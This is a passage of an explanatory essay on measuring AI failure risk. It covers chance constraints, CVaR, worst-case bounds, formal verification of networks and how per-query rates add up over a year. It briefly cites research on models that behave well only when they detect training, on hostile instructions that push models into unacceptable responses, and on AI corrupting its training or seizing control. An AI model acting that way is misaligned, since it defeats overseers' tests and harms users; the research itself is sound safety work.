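Despite these problems, a limit on the probability of failure is easy to state, audit and enforce. An inspector needs a definition of failure, a sample of cases and a count of the failures. Levy and Perl stress that anyone can repeat the test with the same δ and operating domain, and confirm or overturn the certificate. Developers often show instead that they followed a process, but that evidence includes no prediction about the system's behavior that a test could refute.

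Bounding a failure rate also requires fewer assumptions than bounding an average. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives upper bounds on expected cost, CVaR, VaR and the failure rate from a limited number of test runs. The bounds on expected cost and CVaR assume a maximum possible loss, because otherwise a loss too rare to appear in the tests could be large enough to push either measure above any bound. The bounds on VaR and the failure rate don't need this assumption, but they do require the runs to be independent and the test conditions to match real use.

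With such a bound, a regulator can choose how often the test may wrongly pass an unsafe system. Vincent and colleagues warn that this error rate no longer holds if a developer tests several versions and submits the one with the best result. If each of ten unsafe versions has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. Limiting each version's chance to 0.5% keeps the chance that at least one passes to at most 5%, by the union bound.

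Sarykalin and colleagues add that VaR estimates tend to be more stable because they don't depend on the extreme losses that are hardest to measure. They consider this an advantage when those losses are poorly modeled. This makes the estimate more dependable, but the extreme losses can still happen.

A regulator can reduce this weakness by adding a second limit for larger losses. For example, besides limiting losses above $1 million, it could allow a system at most one loss above $5 million per 100 billion queries. A would still pass, but B would fail because it causes about ten such losses in that many queries. The second limit is harder to check because either system would take a century to handle 100 billion queries.

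## What does averaging over the worst cases add?

Adding a second limit for larger losses doesn't fix the weakness of the first, because losses can still exceed the highest limit by any amount. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it rises whenever the losses in that fraction get bigger. Bankers and their regulators usually call it expected shortfall.

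### Calculating the tail average

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave the formula that made CVaR practical. With α as the tail fraction, it is

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)] ]

Here t is a trial cut-off in dollars. The term max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't, and E averages that excess over all outcomes. Dividing by α turns this into an average over the tail alone. The lowest total over all values of t is the CVaR, and the smallest t that produces it is the VaR.

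One of the two services from the last section has a 4% chance per year of losing $10 million. At a 5% tail fraction, 1/α is 20, so a cut-off of zero gives 20 × 4% × $10 million, or $8 million. A cut-off of $5 million gives $9 million, and one of $10 million gives $10 million. The CVaR is the lowest of these values, $8 million. Averaging the losses directly gives the same result, because the worst 5% of years consist of 4% with a $10 million loss and 1% with no loss.

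The formula's total has a single valley as t varies, so a computer can easily find the minimum without first knowing the VaR. With only simulated losses, an analyst can replace the average E with the average over the simulations. For investment portfolios, the whole problem then becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Training a neural network is harder because its loss has many valleys as its weights vary.

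Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that if losses follow a bell curve and the investor needs a fixed average return, minimizing the variance, the VaR or the CVaR leads to the same portfolio. This result doesn't apply to System B, because its many small errors and very rare large one produce losses that are far from a bell curve.

People often describe CVaR as the average of the losses at or beyond the VaR, but this can be badly wrong when losses take discrete values. The single service has a VaR of zero at the 5% level, so every year's loss is at or beyond it, and the average is only $0.4 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper avoided the problem by assuming that losses vary smoothly. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition to discrete losses, which matter in practice because analysts often work with a finite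 list of scenarios.

CVaR can also be read as an allowance for mistaken probabilities. At a 5% tail fraction, it equals the highest expected cost possible if the true probability of each outcome could be up to 20 times the estimate. Raising the service's 4% chance of a loss to 80% gives an expected cost of $8 million, the same as before. Rockafellar and Royset argue more generally that someone who cares only about averages, but doubts the estimated distribution, should act like a risk-averse person who trusts it. However, CVaR gives no protection against a failure that the analyst left out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

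### Pooling and coherence

Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a risk measure and called any measure that meets them all coherent:

- If one system loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of $1 million raises the risk by $1 million.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Pooling two systems never raises their total risk (subadditivity).

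VaR meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. CVaR meets all four, as Wang and Zitikis (2020) note, but so do the expected cost and the largest possible loss, so coherence alone isn't a reason to choose CVaR over those two. The third condition is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks a $20 million loss is more than twice as bad as a $10 million one, perhaps because it would bankrupt the firm, would have to reject that condition or measure losses on a different scale.

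If one company runs both services and they fail independently, it has a 0.16% chance of losing $20 million and a 7.68% chance of losing $10 million. The worst 5% of years then contain all of the $20 million losses, and $10 million losses make up the rest:

(0.16% × $20 million + 4.84% × $10 million) / 5% = $10.32 million

The separate CVaRs add up to $16 million, so pooling reduces the total CVaR by about a third, but it raises the total VaR from zero to $10 million. Under CVaR, a company can no longer pass by moving one service into a subsidiary, because the separate CVaRs always add up to at least as much as the pooled CVaR.

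The reduction depends on the services failing at different times. If both run on the same model and one defect always brings both down, the company has a 4% chance of losing $20 million, and the CVaR is $16 million, exactly the sum of the two services' separate CVaRs. Wang and Zitikis describe this as a general property of the measure, which gives no reduction for losses that always rise and fall together. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore calculate a CVaR that is too low.

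Even a genuine discount can leave losses uncovered if the measure decides how much money a company must set aside. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that a merger can raise the risk that an insurer's capital won't cover its losses. At a 3% tail fraction, each of the two services has a CVaR of $10 million, so two separate companies each holding that much could pay for any loss. A merged company would hold only about $10.5 million. If both services failed in the same year, as they would about once in 625 years, it would be about $9.5 million short. The merged company uses its capital more efficiently, but the people harmed in that year would have been better off with two companies.

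### Systems A and B

When losses are measured per query, the tail fraction is a share of queries. Suppose System A loses $10 once in 1,000 queries, while System B loses $10 once in 10,000 queries and $10 million once in 10 billion.

| Tail fraction (share of queries) | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | $0.01 | $0.002 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $2 |
| Worst 1 in 5,000 | $10 | $10 |
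| Worst 1 in 1 million | $10 | $1,010 |
| Worst 1 in 1 billion | $10 | $1 million |
| Worst 1 in 10 billion | $10 | $10 million |

The first row is the expected cost. In the second, B is still five times better than A because the tail contains every failure. This happens whenever the tail fraction α is at least as large as the failure rate, and the CVaR is then just the expected cost divided by α. For a system that fails once in 1,000 queries, the average over the worst 5% of queries is 20 times the expected cost and adds no information. Tail fractions of 1% to 10%, which are common in finance, are therefore far too large to apply to single queries.

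B is better than A at any tail fraction above 1 in 5,000 and worse at any below it, so whoever chooses α chooses the winner. The choice should depend on the exposure. At 1 billion queries a year, the worst 1 in 1,000 amounts to a million queries, and B's large error is lost among them. The worst 1 in 1 billion amounts to about one query a year, and the worst 1 in 10 billion to about one a decade. An operator who worries about the worst event in ten years of service should use the last of these. (It could also measure the loss over a whole year and average over the worst share of years, which gives different numbers.)

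The table also shows how CVaR and a chance constraint differ. B satisfied the limit of one loss above $1 million per billion queries. Its CVaR at that tail fraction is $1,000,009, so it would exceed a $1 million limit on CVaR by $9. If its large errors cost $10 billion each, B would still satisfy the chance constraint, but its CVaR would rise to about $1 billion. A limit on CVaR is always at least as strict as a limit of the same size on VaR, since the average loss in the tail can't be less than the loss at which the tail begins.

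### Why bank regulators changed their measure

The best-known switch from VaR to CVaR is in the rules for how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from about 30 jurisdictions, introduced these rules in 1996 and let banks calculate their requirements from a 99% VaR. Losses in the 2007–09 financial crisis were well beyond what this capital could absorb.

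The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) attributes part of this to VaR. The measure left out any loss with a probability below 1%, so whole banks had the same incentive as the options traders in the last section to risk rare, severe losses.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) settled on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Banks with ordinary risks would hold about as much capital as they did under the old measure, 99% VaR, while those with large tail risks would hold more. On a bell curve, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 above it. The gap is wider when the tail is fat. If the chance of exceeding a loss falls to a quarter whenever the loss doubles,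 the new measure is about 26% higher than the old one.

The Committee also expected the new measure to give more stable results and to be less sensitive to extreme observations. Sarykalin and colleagues found VaR the more stable of the two when both are set at the same level, but the Committee moved to a tail two and a half times as wide, which contains more data.

Regulators did not trust the new measure on its own. During the crisis, the diversification benefits banks had estimated from past data disappeared. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a bank must calculate its expected shortfall as if the worst 12 months on record, going back at least to 2007, were happening again. It then averages two figures, one with the full discount for diversification between broad types of risk and one with none. For our two services, this would give $13.2 million,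 halfway between $10.3 million and $16 million. A regulator of AI could use the same compromise for services that share a model, since nobody knows in advance how often they will fail together.

Some trading risks have too little price data for a bank to model. For these, the Basel rules require the bank to use a stress scenario, and if it can't produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Most severe AI failures would also have too little data to model, so the rules are a weaker precedent for using CVaR on AI than they first appear. The rules also keep VaR for the risk that borrowers default. Their purpose is to determine how much money a bank must have ready to cover its losses, and money can't make up for deaths caused by an AI failure.

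### Checking a forecast against what happened

An inspector can check a bank's VaR forecast by counting the days when losses exceed it. If the 99% VaR is correct, that should happen on two or three of about 250 trading days a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision still uses this test for bank-wide models, although expected shortfall sets the capital requirement. *In-depth introduction*, an article in the trade press, noted that some found it odd to keep the old test.

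Tail averages are harder to check partly because they are not elicitable. A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best score, on average, to a forecaster who reports the true value. Squared error is such a rule for the average, and a similar rule works for VaR. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such rule exists for CVaR.

We can see why from two services at a 5% tail fraction. The first has a 4% chance of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing, while the second is certain to lose $8 million. Both have a CVaR of $8 million, so a suitable scoring rule would have to make $8 million the best forecast for each. Now suppose a coin toss decides which service will run. Each forecast's expected score is then the average of its expected scores for the two services, so $8 million would still be the best forecast. But the true CVaR is now $8.8 million,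 because the worst 5% of outcomes are 2% with a $10 million loss and 3% with an $8 million loss.

In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that scoring rules do exist for VaR and CVaR together, so an inspector can rank forecasters fairly if each reports both numbers. Gneiting's result also applies only to ranking forecasts. An inspector can still test whether one stated CVaR is too low by comparing it with the average of the losses in the tail.

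The shortage of data is likely to be a bigger obstacle for AI. A bank using a 97.5% expected shortfall gets about six tail days a year to compare with its forecast, while an operator forecasting the worst 1 in 10 billion queries gets about one tail query a decade.

### How much data and caution it takes

We can estimate the size of tail losses only from observations in the tail. With 10,000 test queries, an estimate at a 5% tail fraction uses 500 results, and one at 0.1% uses ten. The error can be large even at a tail fraction that seems modest. A test of B on a million queries would find about 100 small errors and almost certainly no large one. The estimated CVaR for the worst 1 in 1,000 would then be about $1, half the true figure, and nothing in the data would show that it was too low.

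A tester can report an upper bound instead of an estimate. In 2022 Jake Snell, Thomas Zollo and colleagues introduced quantile risk control, which uses a sample of losses to bound the whole distribution at once, and then derives bounds on VaR, CVaR and similar measures. A later method, prompt risk control, applies such bounds to candidate prompts for a language model, so a developer can choose a prompt by its worst responses as well as its average performance. Its tests covered open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions, and code.

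Bounding CVaR is demanding even when testing finds no harm. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 conversations for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and every score is 0. A standard bound on the whole distribution, at 95% confidence, still allows 3.87% of conversations to be harmful. If all of those scored 1, the CVaR over the worst 5% of conversations would be 3.87/5, or 0.77. A bound designed for the case where every score is 0 allows only 0.3% of conversations to be harmful, which lowers the CVaR to 0.06. Using a bound that is tight in the tail therefore makes a large difference. If the developer compares 20 prompts and wants to be 95% confident about all of them, the standard bound rises to 5.5% per prompt. That exceeds the 5% tail, so the bound on CVaR becomes 1, the maximum, and gives the developer no information.

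Like Vincent and colleagues' bounds on CVaR, these require a maximum loss. A harm score has one because its scale has a top value, but capping the score at 1 understates how much worse a deadly answer is than a rude one.

A CVaR limit can also be stricter than its user intends. Planners sometimes use one in place of a chance constraint because it is easier to compute and any plan that meets it also meets the chance constraint. *Optimization Under Rare Events* (Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart, 2024) calculates how much profit this sacrifices in a family of problems where a planner maximizes profit while keeping the probability of an adverse event below δ. As δ shrinks, the answer depends on the tail. With light tails, such as those of a bell curve, the CVaR plan earns almost the same profit as the best plan that meets the chance constraint. With a power law, where losses twice as large are less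 likely by a fixed factor, it earns only a share of that profit, equal to 1 − 1/k, where k is the index of the power law. The planner gives up half the profit if losses twice as large are a quarter as likely (k = 2), and a third if they are one-eighth as likely (k = 3).

With light tails, a loss that exceeds a very high threshold usually exceeds it by a small proportion, so the average loss in the tail (CVaR) is close to the VaR. Under a power law with tail exponent k, the average stays well above the VaR however far into the tail we go, and at k = 2 it is twice as high. If k is 1 or less, the average is infinite and no system can meet a limit on CVaR.

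This caution gives up profit for nothing if the planner cares only about how often a limit is broken, perhaps because any breach stops the service and does the same harm. If the size of the breach matters, the caution has a benefit that Blanchet and colleagues' comparison doesn't include. CVaR also did better than a common alternative, in which the planner simulates many scenarios and requires the plan to work in all of them. With the usual recommended number of scenarios, that plan's share of the best possible profit shrinks towards zero as δ approaches zero.

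### Training a model on its worst cases

Developers can also use CVaR during training, by adjusting the model to reduce the average of its highest losses instead of the average of all its losses. In 2024 Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to fine-tuning language models. The model writes a batch of responses, another model scores them, and the training uses only the lowest-scoring share. Training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to that share, because a model trained only on its failures from the start would have little to learn from. In tests on film-review sentiment and on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the resulting models avoided toxic outputs better than models with ordinary fine-tuning.

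Training on CVaR minimizes only the average loss in the tail, so performance on the other cases may or may not get worse. *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) concludes that this training improves calibration for cases with high losses at the expense of the others. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The paper's equation contains a negative term for the other cases, but the term doesn't reward mistakes there, because it cancels against part of the overall average and leaves only the average loss in the tail.

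In their simulation of a rare disease, a model trained on the average loss had a calibration error of 6.4% overall and 21.1% for patients in the rare-disease group. Training on CVaR reduced these errors to 3.7% and 7.5%. Decisions based on the first model would have hurt the rare-disease group under many assumptions about harms and benefits, even though the model looked helpful overall. Because the overall error fell with CVaR, any losses among ordinary cases were small compared with the gains, at least in this simulated setting.

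Verma and colleagues did not test language models, but they doubt that CVaR is the best way to train a general-purpose model, because so much of the model's value comes from handling ordinary requests. They consider CVaR more promising for fine-tuning on a specific safety-critical task. Mislabeled data is also a problem, because a wrongly labeled example tends to have a high loss and is therefore more likely to end up in the tail, where CVaR training concentrates. This training also can't do much about B's $10 million error, since a batch of a few hundred responses will almost never include a failure that occurs once in 10 billion queries.

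## When should a worst-case bound be required?

An operator who can't tolerate B's $10 million error at any frequency needs a different kind of limit. A worst-case bound applies to the largest loss over a stated set S of inputs or scenarios:

largest L(x) over all x in S ≤ c

A's largest loss on a single query is $10 and B's is $10 million, so any limit between those amounts accepts A and rejects B. Because the formula contains no probabilities, the same limit would reject B even if the large error were a million times rarer.

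CVaR approaches the worst-case loss as the tail fraction shrinks. B's CVaR reaches $10 million for the worst 1 in 10 billion queries and stays there for every smaller tail, because that is the largest loss B can cause. Unlike CVaR, a worst-case bound covers every input in the set, even those the analyst thought would never occur.

### Choosing the set

The worst case depends entirely on what the set S contains. If S contains whole years of use instead of single queries, A's largest loss is $10 billion, because all 1 billion answers could be wrong. A's actual loss is close to $10 million every year, and the chance that it would even double is negligible. B's largest yearly loss would be $10 quadrillion, far more than the world produces in a year. Neither maximum is useful for planning. But if an analyst leaves the one disastrous scenario out of S, B's worst case per query falls from $10 million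 to $10.

Limiting the set to reasonably likely outcomes turns a worst-case bound back into a chance constraint. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves a result that we can restate in terms of losses. Among all sets of outcomes with a total probability of at least 95%, the smallest possible worst-case loss is the VaR at 5%. A worst-case bound therefore adds something only if the set includes scenarios for a reason other than their probability, for example because an attacker could cause them.

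### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization falls between trusting one estimated distribution and ignoring probability. The analyst chooses a set of plausible distributions and judges a system by its highest expected loss under any of them.

If the set contains only one distribution, the result is the expected cost. If it contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst input, so the result is the worst-case bound. CVaR falls between the two, because its set contains only distributions that give each outcome at most 1/α times its estimated probability. Simeone presents the method as a way for a decision maker with limited data to account for not knowing the true distribution.

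B's advantage over A depends heavily on the choice of set. If the analyst has underestimated how often ordinary queries cause the $10 million error, B still has a lower expected cost as long as the true rate is less than nine times the estimate. If instead some queries come from attackers who can trigger a system's worst error at will, each attack costs $10 with A and $10 million with B. B then loses its advantage once attackers send more than about one query in 1.25 billion, or four in five years.

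Unlike CVaR, this method can allow for outcomes that the original estimate left out, as long as some distribution in the set includes them. Someone must still choose how wide to make the set. If it is too narrow, it may exclude the true distribution, and if it is very wide, the result is close to the worst case again.

### When a low probability is no comfort

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker can reuse any input that works. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested five downloadable language models by surrounding the same requests with hostile instructions. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these hostile contexts pushed the chance of an unacceptable response above their threshold.

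Circumstances can also change without an attack. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only then. Such a model could have a failure rate of zero in every test and a high one after release. (ARC's own approach is to estimate probabilities too small to observe by ordinary sampling.)

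Some losses also can't be undone. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, uses this to divide the problem of AI safety. A situation is low-stakes if no single decision, or handful of decisions, can do much damage, so that only average behavior matters over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change and the system starts to fail, the operator retrains it on the new cases, and the failures in the meantime do little damage. In a high-stakes situation, a single failure can do serious harm before anyone corrects it, however good the system's average behavior is.

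Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what its operators want, to at most a constant times ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But the guarantee is of little use if ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, is large compared with everything at stake. If operators retrain daily, each of our systems answers about 2.7 million queries between updates, so ρk is about $27 million for A and $27 trillion for B.

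Average performance therefore seems a reasonable standard for A but not for B. An operator could make B's situation low-stakes without improving the model, by capping the loss from each decision and catching mistakes sooner.

Mathematicians have proved the √T guarantee for simple (convex) training problems, but Christiano only expects something similar for neural networks. The argument also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people. Even under that assumption, Christiano warns that things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people don't understand what the systems are doing.

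In other cases, nobody has a defensible estimate of the probability of harm. There is no long record of how often a new kind of model helps someone build a weapon, and Weitzman's work shows how heavily an average can depend on guesses about such events. Neither a worst-case bound nor an outright prohibition requires such a guess. The prohibitions in the EU AI Act, for example, apply however rarely the banned practice would do harm.

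The usual complaint about worst-case planning, that it devotes too many resources to far-fetched scenarios, carries less weight for any AI system that attackers can reach, because attackers deliberately try to make it fail. The heating-oil planners gave up worst-case planning because they didn't believe the weather was an adversary.

### What verification can prove

Testing can establish a worst-case bound only if the set of inputs is small enough to try every one. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover a whole set, even an infinite one.

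The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early version looked up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which engineers tried replacing with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but situations between the tested points could still produce bad advice. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that this could not happen.

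One requirement is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast. The Reluplex program searches for an input in this range that breaks the rule, and proves that the rule holds if it can show that no such input exists.

The search is hard because of the 300 nodes inside each network. A node passes on its value if that value is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If we knew which nodes output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems for which no one has found a fast method in decades of trying. Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by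 leaving nodes undecided for as long as possible, and settling about a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex took about eight hours in total to prove the head-on requirement for all 42 networks tested. For another requirement, it found an input for which a network's output did not match the original table. It ran out of time on a requirement that covered almost every possible position and speed.

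Verification has since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The overall winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behavior. However, the questions about image classifiers typically concern small changes to a single picture.

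Language models are much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. According to Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers that examine a network's internal calculations do not yet scale to a full language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves several properties at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but only for 1,280 prompts and after replacing part of the model with a simple program.

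Wadhwa and colleagues prove bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt fails an automatic check, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their program explores the possible responses, starting with the most likely, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. If the passing responses found so far have a total probability of 90% and the failing ones 4%, the true failure probability must be between 4% and 10%. This can prove that a model meets a chance constraint on one prompt, but it isn't a worst-case bound.

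### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The proof can also be probabilistic, showing that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some limit.

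A proof lets people rely on a system without trusting the company that built it, and AI is making proofs easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. People don't have to trust these models either, because a proof checker rejects incorrect proofs.

The world model is harder to get right. Reluplex proved what advice the ACAS Xu networks give, but not that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft fly. Such a model is feasible, but a general-purpose assistant affects the world mainly through what people do with its answers, which nobody can predict nearly as precisely. A cautious world model could allow for every reaction that can't be ruled out, but then very few useful answers would meet the bound.

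Specifications can be wrong too. One ACAS Xu requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that the behavior turned out to be acceptable. That mistake was found because the proof failed, but when a specification is too lax, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the specification. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees are only as good as the automatic check they choose.

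Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 contest, the winning program gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the program in fourth place gave 94. Ladner and colleagues hope future contests will require each program to supply a proof that others can check.

These doubts are less serious for a narrow system, such as a controller for a machine with well-understood physics, than for a chatbot.

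### Would any general-purpose model pass?

The main objection to worst-case bounds is that no useful general-purpose model could meet one over all inputs. Suppose a chatbot must never output a certain dangerous text. If it can repeat what a user types, it will break the rule when a user types that text and asks for it back. Language models also usually sample each token from a distribution that gives every token a nonzero probability, so almost any text is a possible response to any prompt. A program that always printed the same refusal would meet the bound, but it would be useless.

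Even modest guarantees can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One design, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each color value on a scale of 0 to 255, classified 85% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A verifier could prove that 60% would still be classified correctly after any such change. When the limit was raised to 8, the figures fell to 58% and 35%. Language models can also be sensitive to small changes. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

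One reply is to limit the system's actions instead of its outputs. For example, the company's server enforces the refund agent's $200 limit, so the limit holds whatever the model outputs, even under attack. The proof then only has to cover a short piece of ordinary software, however large the model is. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) also verifies the predictable software around a language model but not the model itself. If B's large errors are mistaken payments, a cap of $1,000 per payment would reduce its worst case per query from $10 million to $1,000 and halve its expected cost. B would also need a daily cap, since an attacker could repeat the error.

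Caps can delay legitimate actions. A customer who is owed $300, for example, has to wait for a person to approve the refund. Caps also limit only what a system does directly, so they can't limit what a reader does with instructions for making a toxin. Still, a worst-case bound seems reasonable to require for actions that could do irreversible damage or that attackers could trigger, provided a cap or a permission can enforce it. Requiring one for everything else a model might write would mostly amount to a ban.

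Another reply is to restrict the set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* concludes that practical verification needs a set whose structure the proof can use, such as all inputs that follow a fixed grammar. A bank could require a worst-case bound for payment orders in a standard format and a chance constraint for open conversation.

A suitable set of inputs is hard to define for ordinary language, as one problem in the 2026 contest shows. The problem uses small networks that classify sentences, such as by recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Software turns each sentence and its rephrasings into lists of 30 numbers, and the set is the smallest box that contains them all. The two best programs settled all 1,080 questions, with proofs for 418 boxes and counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence,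 and a user may find a rephrasing that falls outside the box.

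## How does a per-query rate become the risk of a whole deployment?

A bank that uses a chance constraint for open conversation still has to choose a failure rate per query, and the right rate depends on how many queries it expects. Two formulas relate this rate to the risk over a year of use. One assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't.

### The two formulas

If a system fails at a rate of p per query, its expected number of failures over n queries is np. System A answers a billion queries a year with one error per 1,000, so its expected number of errors is a million a year. Like the formula for expected cost, this formula holds even when failures are dependent.

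If failures are independent, the system gets through all n queries without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

The approximation is very close when p is small, so the risk depends only on the product np. A billion queries with a failure rate of one in 10 billion give np = 0.1, as do 100 actions by an agent finishing a task, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Both have a 9.5% chance of at least one failure.

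| Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose an operator handles a billion queries a year and wants the chance of a severe failure in that year to stay below 1%. Then the expected number of failures, np, can be at most about 0.01, so the per-query rate p can be at most about 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion.

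That rate is only good enough for a billion queries. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, up from about 1 billion the previous December. At that volume, a rate of one in 100 billion would produce about nine severe failures a year. Keeping the chance of any severe failure in a year at 1% would require a rate of about one in 90 trillion.

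A limit on the failure rate per query allows more failures as use grows, whereas a limit on the yearly chance of failure requires each query to become safer. The per-query limit is easier to defend when the person who takes the risk also benefits from the query, but the yearly limit makes more sense for disasters that would hurt people who never used the service.

### A and B over a year

If failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is (np)ᵏ × exp(−np) / k!. For B's $10 million errors, np is 0.1 a year. B's small errors add about $1 million in costs every year.

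| Large errors in the year | Chance | B's bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | about $1 million |
| One | 9.0% | about $11 million |
| Two or more | 0.5% | about $21 million or more |

B's worst 5% of years include every year with two or more large errors, and the rest have one. These years average about 1.1 large errors, so B's CVaR at a 5% tail fraction is about $12.0 million. A's annual cost hardly varies, so its CVaR is $10.0 million. A is therefore the better choice by CVaR, although B's expected cost is only a fifth of A's.

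| Worst share of years | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| All years | $10.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $10.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 10% | $10.0 million | $11.0 million |
| 5% | $10.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 1% | $10.0 million | $15.8 million |

Over a year of use, B is better for any tail fraction above one-ninth and worse for any below it. When we measured losses per query, the threshold was one in 5,000. The threshold is higher over a year, even though the systems are the same, because a year's total combines B's rare large errors with many harmless queries.

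The result also depends on how much people use the systems. If each handled 2 billion queries a year, A's CVaR at 5% would double to $20.0 million, while B's would rise only to $15.7 million, so B would have the lower risk by this measure. Independent large errors partly average out as use grows, so B's losses in bad years grow more slowly than its traffic.

The operator and its customers may prefer different systems. Suppose a million customers each send 1,000 queries a year, for a total of a billion. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, a customer loses an average of about $35 with A and $31 with B, so customers who bear their own losses should narrowly prefer B. At the same tail fraction, the operator should prefer A if it pays for the errors. A CVaR limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose losses it covers and over what period.

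### When failures share a cause

Failures are dependent if one makes others more likely. For example, a faulty update can cause the same error in thousands of conversations. For a given failure rate, this kind of dependence lowers the chance of at least one failure and raises the chance of very many failures.

Suppose B's large errors come in batches of ten. The operator should still expect 0.1 of them a year, but a batch arrives only about once a century. The chance of any large error in a year falls from 9.5% to just under 1%, so B now meets the 1% limit it previously exceeded. But a bad year now costs about $101 million instead of $11 million, and B's CVaR at 5% rises from $12.0 million to $21 million. B is now safer by the chance constraint but more dangerous by CVaR, which an insurer covering the losses would surely prefer to use.

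Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to describe shared causes in systems with backups. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the duplicates at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at one in 1,000 and no shared causes, both duplicates fail together once in a million uses. If β is 1%, they fail together about 11 times as often, and if β is 10%, about 100 times as often. A third duplicate would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The same calculation applies when a company has one AI model check another's answers. If the checker misses the mistakes the first model tends to make, adding more checkers of the same kind helps little.

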